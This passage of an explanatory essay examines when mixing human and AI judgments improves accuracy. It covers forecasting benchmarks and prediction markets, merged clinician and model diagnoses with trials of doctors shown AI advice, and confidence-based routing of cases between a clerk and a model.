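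The second figure looks doubtful. The experts' mean squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% every time. By comparison, the median prediction of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.111 on an early ForecastBench question set. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. Both results could come from a mistake in matching forecasts to outcomes, which would give the experts and GPT-5 the same false errors. The survey experiments are probably a better guide.

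The researchers also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. Some prompts asked the model to predict people's errors and correct for them, or to reason differently from a human explanation. Others withheld background information or asked for a contrarian forecast. Of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation between their errors negative, at −0.34. The model's own error rose by almost a quarter, but mixing its forecasts with people's reduced error by 6.5% relative to people's recalibrated forecasts alone, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary prompt. One success in 12 combinations is too few to recommend the method.

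Byun and Wilder also fitted weights on all topics but one and tested them on the one left out. The results varied widely between topics, so weights fitted on questions about interest rates may not suit questions about elections.

### How the best models compare with people

The weight human forecasts should get also depends on how accurate models have become, which is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions are often about one-off events and require more judgment than ForecastBench's other questions, which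 are about data series such as share prices.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the test could not rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the accuracy is equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, notes that the initial group of superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

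Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes claims that AI models now forecast as well as superforecasters. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which discusses results up to April 2026, gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions and the best AI 0.059. It also reports that three of four Google DeepMind models that had ranked above the superforecasters in March fell below them within weeks, as more questions resolved.

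Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus score professionals and bots head to head on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals beat a team of the best bots in all four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Their lead ranged from 8.9 to 20.0 points, although chance could explain the smallest lead. Those bots are now more than a year old. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander extended the trend in Metaculus data to July 2026 and projected about 31 points for the best AI systems and 36 for the top professionals. This projection is consistent with the view that the best systems are close to the best people and may have caught up on some kinds of question.

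Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are a harder standard. The price of a contract works as the crowd's probability. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) took 150 questions from the markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, saved search results every two days while the questions were open, and later gave the same results to each model. On the 144 questions that could be scored, the market's last price before the event had a Brier score of 0.176. The best of four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.217. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, scored 0.208, and there are stronger models now.

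Averaging several models doesn't close this gap. The average of the four models scored 0.219, slightly worse than the best one, which suggests that the models made many of the same errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with prices on the prediction market Manifold from each model's training cutoff date, so the market had no later news to draw on. Single models still had Brier scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's, and the average of the models was about twice as bad as the market. If a company already has a good crowd forecast, replacing it with an average of models is unlikely to help.

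### Mixing models with crowds and markets

A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast, just as the baker improves her software's. Halawi and colleagues reported an early success with language models in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), where a weighted average with 80% of the weight on the crowd could beat both the crowd and their model. Three later studies tested such averages with different models and questions, and two found a gain.

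| Study | People's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Weight on people | Did the mix beat the better source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | 0.111 | 0.126 | About 0.67 | Yes |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.076* | 0.095 | 0.80 to 0.97 | Yes, but a later test was inconclusive |
| Tao and colleagues | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.5 and 0.8 | No |

*This score includes some forecasts from statistical models. The weights are for markets and crowds only.

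Alur and colleagues built their system at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and another agent looks into their disagreements. The researchers tested the system on 322 market questions about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system was less accurate than the market, but it should still get about a third of the weight when the two are averaged. If a third was the best possible weight, the formula above implies that the average would score about 0.106, around 5% better than the market.

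Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used much weaker models without access to search. They had 4,974 resolved questions, each with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They went through the questions in order of date and fitted weights for combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones, using only outcomes known at the time. The best single model had a Brier score 25% higher (worse) than the recalibrated existing forecasts, yet the combination beat those forecasts by 3.35%. On 1,173 later questions they had set aside, the gain was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

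The gain depended heavily on which human forecast the models were combined with. Adding the models lowered the Brier score by nearly 7% on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform, but made almost no difference on Polymarket, a prediction market. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by how many people had taken part or how much they had traded. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A large crowd's forecast probably already includes most of what a model could add, although other differences between popular and unpopular questions might explain the result.

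In *ForecastGym*, even a mix with 80% of the weight on the market had a Brier score of 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. The published scores imply that D, the average squared difference between the market's forecasts and the models' average, was about 0.034. The gap in Brier scores, G, was 0.043. Since D was smaller than G, no positive weight on the models would have improved on the market's score. The errors had a correlation of about 0.92, and weight on the models would have helped only if the correlation had been below about 0.90.

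Tao and colleagues used an AI judge to examine the forecasts where models were much less accurate than the market. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models lacked as to evidence they misread. In one case, every search service returned projections that an album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Better reasoning could not have closed this gap, because the useful information was in sales tracking data rather than news articles.

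In other cases the models had the evidence they needed. They came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports bets, and where the evidence pointed toward the eventual outcome, they did about as well as the market or better. This suggests fitting different weights for different kinds of question. Tiwari and colleagues fitted different weights for different sources, which improved the Brier score by about 0.001 over using one set of weights everywhere. The gain is small, so this is a refinement to try once a simple mix works.

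Bridgewater's mix may have succeeded where the *ForecastGym* mix failed because Bridgewater's agents could follow up on what they found, while the *ForecastGym* models had to work with saved results. The questions also differed, with nearly three-quarters of those in *ForecastGym* about sports or culture. Leaked information may also have helped Bridgewater's system, which was tested on past events, because a search engine can return pages that reveal what happened even when told to exclude later ones. Tao and colleagues repeated some of their searches after the events with date filters on, and the results all but revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of questions, depending on the search service. Alur and colleagues checked for this and estimated that only 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. I would still be more confident in a gain measured on questions whose outcomes were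 not yet known.

None of these weights applies to one person working alone. A market or crowd has already averaged away many individual errors, so a single analyst's forecast usually deserves less weight. Even a survey of the public may deserve little weight when the system is strong. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the public's median forecast scored 0.145 and Bridgewater's system scored 0.108. By the check above, the public's forecast would deserve weight only if it typically differed from the system's by more than about 19 percentage points. Superforecasters scored 0.111, so a typical difference of about 6 points would be enough for them.

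### When the model has seen the crowd's forecast

A model that searches the web may find the crowd's forecast and copy part of it. Its forecasts then look more accurate, but they add less information to what the crowd already knows. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by having models forecast the same questions with and without seeing the crowd's forecast. Seeing it improved the models' Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098. However, the correlation between the models' forecasts and the crowd's rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the largest possible gain from combining the two fell by 53%. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that adds less to the combined forecast.

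Access to the crowd's forecast can also hide how little a model contributes. On 76 market questions, Alur and colleagues found that showing the market price to a model without search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found the same problem in ForecastBench, where 442 forecasters scored worse than the market prices they had received. None beat those prices by more than luck could explain, given that the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters.

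A strong system can sometimes forecast better when given the market price. With search, Bridgewater's system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, both better than the market on those 76 questions. Giving the system the price is reasonable for someone who wants a single forecast and has no way to fit weights. But the resulting forecast already takes the price into account, so averaging it with the market would count the market twice.

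Leaving the crowd's number out of the prompt isn't enough to keep the forecasts separate. Alur and colleagues also blocked the largest prediction market sites, and Tao and colleagues removed any search result that showed the question's own market price, which was 6.5% of all results. The person also needs to make their forecast without seeing the model's.

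## Combining clinicians' and models' diagnoses

A hospital can combine a doctor's and a language model's diagnoses of the same patient in two ways. It can collect them separately and merge them with a formula, as the baker averages her forecast with the software's. Or it can show the model's diagnosis to the doctor, who then decides.

On written cases, merging a doctor's diagnosis with a model's has produced better results than either alone. But doctors who were shown a model's diagnosis have often done little better than doctors who weren't, and they did much worse when the model was wrong.

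### Merging separate diagnoses

Two diagnoses can't be averaged, and there are too many possible diseases to treat the choice as a yes-or-no question. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine them in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Their cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals submit cases for others to solve. Each case is a vignette, a short written description of a patient. One describes a 40-year-old woman whose chest pain has worsened for two weeks, with a cough and a fever. She is wheezing, her X-ray is normal, and her social history mentions recent construction in Ohio.

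Nearly 3,700 physicians had given 40,762 answers to 2,133 of these cases, or about 19 per case. An answer could be a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses in order. The physicians never saw the models' answers, and the researchers formed groups of physicians and models only by combining their answers in calculations.

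To merge the lists, a computer first has to treat "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis. The researchers converted every answer into a code from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that stores synonyms under one code. After tidying the wording, they found an exact match for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language model trained on medical text to find the entry closest in meaning.

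Each diagnosis then earns points from everyone who listed it. If judge j has weight w_j and puts diagnosis d in place r_j, the total is

score(d) = sum of w_j / r_j over all judges who listed d

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 thinks the woman with chest pain has histoplasmosis, a fungal infection common in the Ohio Valley, and lists asthma second. A model with a weight of 1.3 lists bronchitis, then histoplasmosis, then pneumonia. (These answers and weights are invented.)

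| Diagnosis | Points from the physician | Points from the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histoplasmosis | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Bronchitis | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Asthma | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Histoplasmosis scores highest, even though the model has more weight and ranked bronchitis first. When the physician's list leaves out the model's first choice, as it does here, the physician's first choice wins if the model ranks that diagnosis second and has less than twice the physician's weight. If the physician had listed bronchitis second instead of asthma, bronchitis would have won with 1.80 points.

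The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested the merged lists on the rest. Every judge starts with a weight of 1. When a judge gets a training case right, their weight rises by the share of the group that got it wrong, so in a pair, the weights change only when exactly one of the two is right. After many cases, the ratio of the model's weight to the physician's is close to the ratio of the override risk to the correction opportunity. All physicians shared one weight because many had solved only a few cases.

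Merging one physician's list of diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either list alone. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct approximate joint outcome tables for the best model, Claude 3 Opus. Here "right" means the correct diagnosis was among the top five.

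| | One physician and the model | Five physicians and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41% | 59% |
| Only the physician or physicians right | 10% | 19% |
| Only the model right | 25% | 7% |
| Both wrong | 24% | 15% |
| Oracle ceiling | 76% | 85% |

The model was right in 66% of cases and a single physician in 51%, but the physician could still have corrected the model in 10% of all cases. Across the five models, physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed. A group of five physicians was right in 78% of cases, and the model could have corrected the group in only 7% of all cases.

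Ranking the diagnoses makes part of this gain easy to get. An earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024), reports that Claude's first three guesses included the right diagnosis in 61.8% of cases and all five in 65.0%, so the last two added only about 3 points. A physician's first choice was right in at least a fifth of the cases that a model missed, which for Claude is about 7% of all cases. With the weights that the table implies, the physician's first choice usually takes third place on the merged list and pushes Claude's fifth guess off it. This change should raise accuracy by at least 4 points.

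A second model could do about as well on this measure. Adding GPT-4 to Claude raised the share of cases with the right diagnosis in the top five to 69.8%, and combining all five models raised it to 71.8%. Unlike adding physicians, though, adding models barely improved the accuracy of the first diagnosis on the list. Claude's first choice was right in 48.7% of cases, and no combination of models did better than 48.8%.

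The likely reason is that the models often agreed on the same wrong diagnosis. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same disease. SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, so independent wrong answers tend to differ, while correct answers match and their points add up. Yes-or-no questions lack this advantage because two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer.

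Two features of the study probably make the physicians' and the models' errors look more different than they were. A physician could stop after one diagnosis, while each model had to give five, so physicians may have considered some of the diagnoses that "only the model" got right without writing them down. The matching could also count a model's correct diagnosis as wrong because of its wording, and then credit a physician with correcting an error the model hadn't made. Including five solved cases in the prompt raised Claude's top-five score from 58.5% to 65.0%, perhaps partly because the examples showed how answers on the platform are worded.

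All five models are also long out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) still relied on it as evidence that physicians and models err differently. The method would work with any model, but the gain would probably be smaller with a current one. If a current model missed 10% of these cases and a physician caught 30% of those, the correction opportunity would be 3% instead of 10%. The physician would probably catch fewer than 30%, because the cases a stronger model misses are likely to be harder.

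Someone also has to choose one diagnosis from the merged list of five and treat the patient. Unless the hospital always acts on the first diagnosis, it has to show the list to a doctor.

### When a person adds more than a second model

A second model usually costs far less than a physician's time, so a hospital should ask whether the physician adds more than another model would. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derives a condition for when a person does add more. It defines a person and a model as complementary only if together they outperform both a pair of people and a pair of models, which is a different test from whether they outperform the better of the two alone.

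In their theory, each judge gives every possible answer a score and favors the one with the highest score. A judge's strength, d, is how far the right answer's score typically stands above the others, measured in standard deviations. The correlation ρ shows how far two judges' scores are off in the same direction. If someone combines the scores in the best possible way, the strength of a person (P) and a model (M) together is given by

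d_PM² = (d_P² + d_M² − 2ρ_PM d_P d_M) / (1 − ρ_PM²)

For two equally strong models, it is

d_MM² = 2d_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)

The person is the better addition if and only if the first result is larger than the second. A person who is less accurate than a second model can therefore still be the better addition, provided the two models are much more alike than the person and the first model.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations from 4,800 noisy images labeled by people and image classifiers. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. For their theoretical predictions, they used 0.33 for a person and a classifier and 0.71 for two classifiers. With those values, a person needs at least 72% of the classifier's strength to be a better addition than a second classifier.

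For yes-or-no questions, the formulas give the following results when the first model is right 85% of the time:

| Second judge | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Another model that is right 85% of the time | 86.9% |
| A person who is right 85% of the time | 89.8% |
| A person who is right 78% of the time | 87.1% |
| A person who is right 65% of the time | 85.0% |

A person breaks even when they are right about 77% of the time. Someone who is right 65% of the time adds practically nothing, even though they are well above chance and their errors are fairly different from the model's.

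These figures assume that the combination makes full use of each judge's confidence, because two conflicting yes-or-no answers don't show which judge to believe. In the experiment, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifiers gave a probability for every label. The researchers used cases with known answers to learn how reliable each kind of confidence was. Pairing a person with a classifier generally worked well, but a person paired with AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, did not always beat two people.

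The correlations come from pictures of things like cats, boats and ovens, so they may not apply to a hospital's patients. But the hospital can run the same comparison on its own past cases by adding a second model before it adds a second reader.

### Showing the model's diagnosis to a doctor

When a model assists a doctor, the doctor takes the place of the formula in combining their diagnoses. An early trial with a language model showed how much of the model's accuracy can be lost this way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

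The comparison was a little unfair to the physicians, because the researchers carefully wrote the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the physicians had to write their own. GPT-4 is also obsolete. The trial matters now mainly because it showed that giving physicians a model that diagnoses better than they do doesn't automatically improve their diagnoses.

The joint outcome table for one physician and Claude 3 Opus helps explain how this happens. Treat the figures as final answers, so that the physician alone is right in 51% of cases and the model in 66%. Let f be the share of the model's 25% of corrections that the physician accepts. Let g be the share of the physician's own 10% of corrections that they give up because the model disagrees. The physician's accuracy with the model is then

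51% + 25% × f − 10% × g

A physician who defers to the model in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, reaches 55.5% accuracy, which is better than working alone but more than 10 points worse than copying the model. A physician who gives up a fifth of their own right answers must accept more than 68% of the model's corrections to beat it. This requires being able to tell when the model is right, rather than trusting it more or less in general.

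A newer trial compared a certified medical AI product with ordinary search tools. In the ALLIANCE trial, a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases. They first answered unaided and then consulted either the AI product, called Prof. Valmed, or conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the results:

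| | With the AI product | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right before consulting the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis right afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Physicians improved by about 11 or 12 points with either tool, so a trial that had only compared their answers before and after using the AI would have looked like a success. The AI group worked more than twice as fast. Yesil Science describes this as speeding up confident mistakes, and the researchers did find overconfidence and too much reliance on the AI. Still, physicians using the AI were about as accurate as those using the other tool, so the time saved is a real benefit in a busy clinic, but the result does not support buying the product to reduce misdiagnosis.

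Comparing the product's answers with the physicians' case by case could show why accuracy was no higher. If the product was right in only a third of these cases, the physicians got about as much from it as they could have by copying its answers. If it was right far more often, they rejected many of its correct answers, and a better interface or a rule for merging the two sets of answers might help.

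*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI model's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but seeing the model's predictions did not, even though the model was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

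The average hid the fact that predictions helped when the model was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with what a person who combined the evidence correctly would have concluded. They found that radiologists gave the model's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

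The second mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. For example, a radiologist who suspects disease because of a faint shadow becomes more confident when the model predicts disease because of the same shadow. An uncertain prediction can also do harm by making a radiologist doubt a diagnosis they were rightly sure of.

Correcting only one of these mistakes might not help. A radiologist who learns to trust the model more but still counts the same shadow twice will become more overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome both mistakes, it is usually best to have either a radiologist or the model judge each case alone, rather than a radiologist who sees the model's prediction.

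### When the model's diagnosis is wrong

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to see whether doctors catch them. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, by Qazi and colleagues. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test result that the physicians had never received.

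All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six cases and could consult the AI's suggestions. All six suggestions were sound for half of the physicians, while three contained planted errors for the other half. The group with only sound suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%.

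The two groups differed by 11.6 points across all six cases. If they did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Amoei and colleagues estimate the loss at 14 to 18 points, probably after statistical adjustment. Whichever figure is right, physicians who had just learned to check an AI model's answers still missed many serious errors.

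Everyone in the trial took the course, and physicians without it might have done even worse, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

In a larger experiment, published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. With an ordinary model, their accuracy rose by only 2.9 points.

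Comparing the two figures gives a rough limit on how much bias a hospital can tolerate. Suppose its model works like the ordinary one for most patients and like the biased one for one group, such as the very old. If that group makes up more than about a fifth of patients, the clinicians would do better on average without the model. Below that share, the model can help slightly on average while making diagnoses much worse for that group, and the hospital won't notice unless it checks the groups separately.

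Explanations did little to protect the clinicians. The researchers showed some of them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. This should have helped them notice when it relied on the wrong part, but the loss was still 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. A clinician who sees the highlighted area still has to work out whether it is a good reason for the diagnosis. An explanation can also be false, as it was in the Lahore case.

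Physicians ignored good advice in one trial and followed bad advice in another. The formula above allows for both because f and g are separate. A physician can reject many of the model's corrections and still give up right answers when the model's argument for a wrong one is convincing. Changing the order of the opinions may not prevent this. In a trial that varied whether the physician or the AI answered first, physicians' reasoning scores did not differ significantly.

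A merging formula uses only the diagnoses and their ranks, so a convincing argument can't change its result. It can still give the wrong answer. If a physician correctly lists myasthenia gravis first and a more heavily weighted model lists ALS first, ALS will head the merged list unless the model also ranks myasthenia gravis highly. But the physician's diagnosis stays on the list, where the next person can see it, whereas a physician assisted by the model may drop the diagnosis before writing it down.

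### How models and clinicians compare alone

Whether a clinician should see the model's answer also depends on how accurately each diagnoses alone. The best AI systems now diagnose difficult written cases far more accurately than individual physicians do. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a language model act as a panel of physicians deciding what to ask and which tests to order. The system starts with a short summary of the patient, and a second AI model reveals each further finding only on request. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how the researchers built this test from 304 hard cases in *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

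MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 22% without textbooks or online references and in 36% with them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Physicians who are this much less accurate than the system can improve its accuracy only slightly. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the journal cases. If its errors were unrelated to those of the physicians with references, a physician would be right on 36% of the missed cases, so the correction opportunity would be about 6%. The same calculation gives about 9% for the emergency cases. Both figures would be lower if cases that are hard for the system are also hard for physicians, as they were in the study by Zöller and colleagues.

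However, the physicians worked alone, while a hospital would usually send patients like those in the journal to specialists. A team with the right specialist might catch many more of the system's errors. The emergency cases are probably the fairer comparison, and physicians did much worse than the system on those too.

A study in *Science* also found that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases (epocrates, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026).

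The results differ for images, at least for the most experienced specialists. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) compares 652 physicians with several AI models on 1,117 cases, each with photographs of a skin lesion. The physicians and models chose among nine kinds of diagnosis, and the cases included rare lesions and poor photographs.

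| | Diagnosis right |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, using only magnified images of the lesion | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, also using ordinary photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than a year of experience | 59.1% |
| An older image classifier | 56.7% |

PanDerm is a specialized model for skin images, and the physicians' tests ended in August 2025, so a newer model might well close a 2-point gap. The gap between beginners and experts matters more when dividing work. The same model would be more accurate than a new doctor but less accurate than an expert, so a clinic can't use one rule for all its staff.

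The ranking also depended on the task. PanDerm clearly outperformed physicians as a whole at telling harmless lesions from malignant ones. It correctly recognized 94% of harmless lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. But judging by its overall score on this task, it caught only about 70% of the malignant ones, and the expert dermatologists caught the most. The model could therefore spare many patients an unnecessary biopsy, and experts could still save lives by questioning it when it calls a lesion harmless.

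### Written cases and real patients

Nearly all of these results come from written cases, which differ from patients in ways that can favor either side. Most obviously, someone has already gathered the information. The construction in Ohio is in the vignette because its author thought it worth mentioning. In a clinic, a doctor would have to ask about it, and the patient might not think it relevant. The platform's editors also check that each vignette contains enough information to support the right diagnosis, but the information available about a real patient may not be enough. MAI-DxO has to ask for its information, but the AI model that answers has the case file, while a real patient may be frightened or have a poor memory.

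Vignettes also remove much of what a doctor could add. A doctor who sees a patient in person may notice that the patient is short of breath when he sits down, or learn from his wife that he has stopped taking his pills. Facts like these are medical examples of Meehl's broken leg. When the doctor and the model are given the same page of text, they can differ only in reasoning and knowledge, where current models are strongest.

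Common and straightforward illnesses are underrepresented on the platform, perhaps because its editors favor interesting cases. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. If merging diagnoses improves accuracy by 5 percentage points on cases like theirs, but only one patient in five is that puzzling and clinicians and models all diagnose the others correctly, the gain across the whole clinic is 1 point. A hospital might do better to use merging only for patients whose diagnosis is in doubt.

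A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. The scores above don't reflect how much harm an error causes. Confusing two diseases that call for the same treatment does no harm, while missing a heart attack can be fatal.

EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. A joint outcome table from that study would be more useful to other hospitals than separate accuracy figures for the model and the physicians. Amoei and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has published such a table for unaided clinicians and a language model on cases from a hospital that uses the model.

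## Sending each case to a person or to a model

The chest X-ray experiment suggested that either a radiologist or the model, working alone, should usually judge each image. Routing then needs a rule for deciding which of them gets each image, usually before the radiologist has looked at it.

A router therefore has less information than a rule that merges two finished answers. It has to predict from the model's answer and confidence whether the person would do better. But nobody has to read the cases that the model decides, which is often the main reason to use a router.

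### Building a router

An insurance office needs a confidence score for each of the model's answers before it can route its claims. Many classifiers produce one automatically. For a language model, a score can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each word it might write next. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked GPT-4o whether a statement was true or false, then divided the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

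Raw scores are often too high or too low, so the office next has to calibrate them. It takes past claims with known answers, groups them by raw score, and replaces each score with the share of its group that the model got right. If the model was right on 80% of the claims it scored at 95%, the office treats later scores of 95% as 80%.

Then the office sets a threshold, and the clerk gets every claim below it. Suppose the 1,000 claims from the earlier example fall into three groups:

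| Model's calibrated confidence | Claims | Model right | Clerk right | Only the clerk right | Only the model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 55%) | 160 | 88 | 108 | 50 | 30 |
| Medium (about 81%) | 240 | 195 | 170 | 20 | 45 |
| High (about 95%) | 600 | 567 | 502 | 10 | 75 |

If the clerk decides only the low-confidence claims, the office gains 50 right answers and loses 30, so accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. If the clerk also decides the medium group, accuracy falls to 84.5%, slightly below the model alone, because the clerk is right on 71% of that group and the model on 81%. A rule such as "a person checks everything below 90%" doesn't account for how well the person does on those cases.

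The clerk also reads 160 claims for a net gain of 20 right answers, or eight claims for each. An office that finds this too expensive can send the clerk only those claims on which the clerk's chance of being right exceeds the model's by a set margin.

Finally, the office has to test the router on claims that weren't used to set it up. Someone who tries ten thresholds on the same claims and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. The result to beat is the model's 85%. Even 1,000 new claims give only a rough answer, because a measured gain of 2 points would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

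A router can choose better than chance and still lower accuracy. Suppose another router hands the clerk 30 of the 80 claims that only the clerk gets right and 45 of the 150 that only the model gets right. It hands over 37.5% of the claims where the clerk would help and 30% of those where the clerk would hurt, but accuracy falls to 83.5% because there are nearly twice as many claims of the second kind. To beat the model alone, the first percentage must be more than 150/80, or 1.875, times the second. In general, that minimum ratio is the override risk divided by the correction opportunity.

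### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose the model reports 85% confidence on every claim and is right on 85% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help decide which claims to send to a person. Sending a random fifth of the claims to a person who is right 78% of the time would lower overall accuracy to 83.6%.

A router needs discrimination, which means that right answers tend to have higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The office can measure this by repeatedly picking one of the model's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, and counting how often the right answer has the higher score. If the scores are worthless, this happens half the time. In the table above, it happens about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Calibrating the scores usually doesn't change this figure, because it keeps their order.

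A score that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones may still not show where a person would do better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyzes this problem for one model that hands cases to another. Handing over low-confidence cases lowers accuracy if the second model is even less accurate on them than the first. Similarly, if a model can't read a claim form because coffee was spilled on it, a clerk may not be able to either.

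In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta simulated this kind of routing using data from 2019 in which people and an image classifier sorted the same 100 pictures. Their rule used the classifier's confidence to decide whether the AI, people, or people with AI advice should handle each picture. It could also use the time saved on easy pictures to assign several people to a hard one. The rule raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points over one unaided person per picture, compared with 8.9 points when the AI sorted everything and 11.7 when people sorted everything with its advice. But in the part of the data where people and the AI found the same pictures hard, the rule had no advantage over the AI alone, gaining 9.1 points compared with 9.4.

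When the model is confidently wrong, its errors never reach a person. In the office's table, the model makes 33 errors with high confidence, and the clerk would have corrected 10 of them. Moving the threshold to send those cases to the clerk would fix the 10 errors but lose 75 right answers. Calibration doesn't solve the problem either, because a group of claims with 95% accuracy could consist of ordinary claims that the model always gets right and one new type of fraud that it always misses.

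People who know some of the model's weaknesses can send the affected cases to a person. The earlier rule that gave the clerk every handwritten claim reached 89% without any confidence score. To look for unknown weaknesses, the office can have the clerk judge a small random sample of the high-confidence claims. This will correct few errors, but it gives the office a chance to notice the new fraud.

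### Training the rule on both sides' errors

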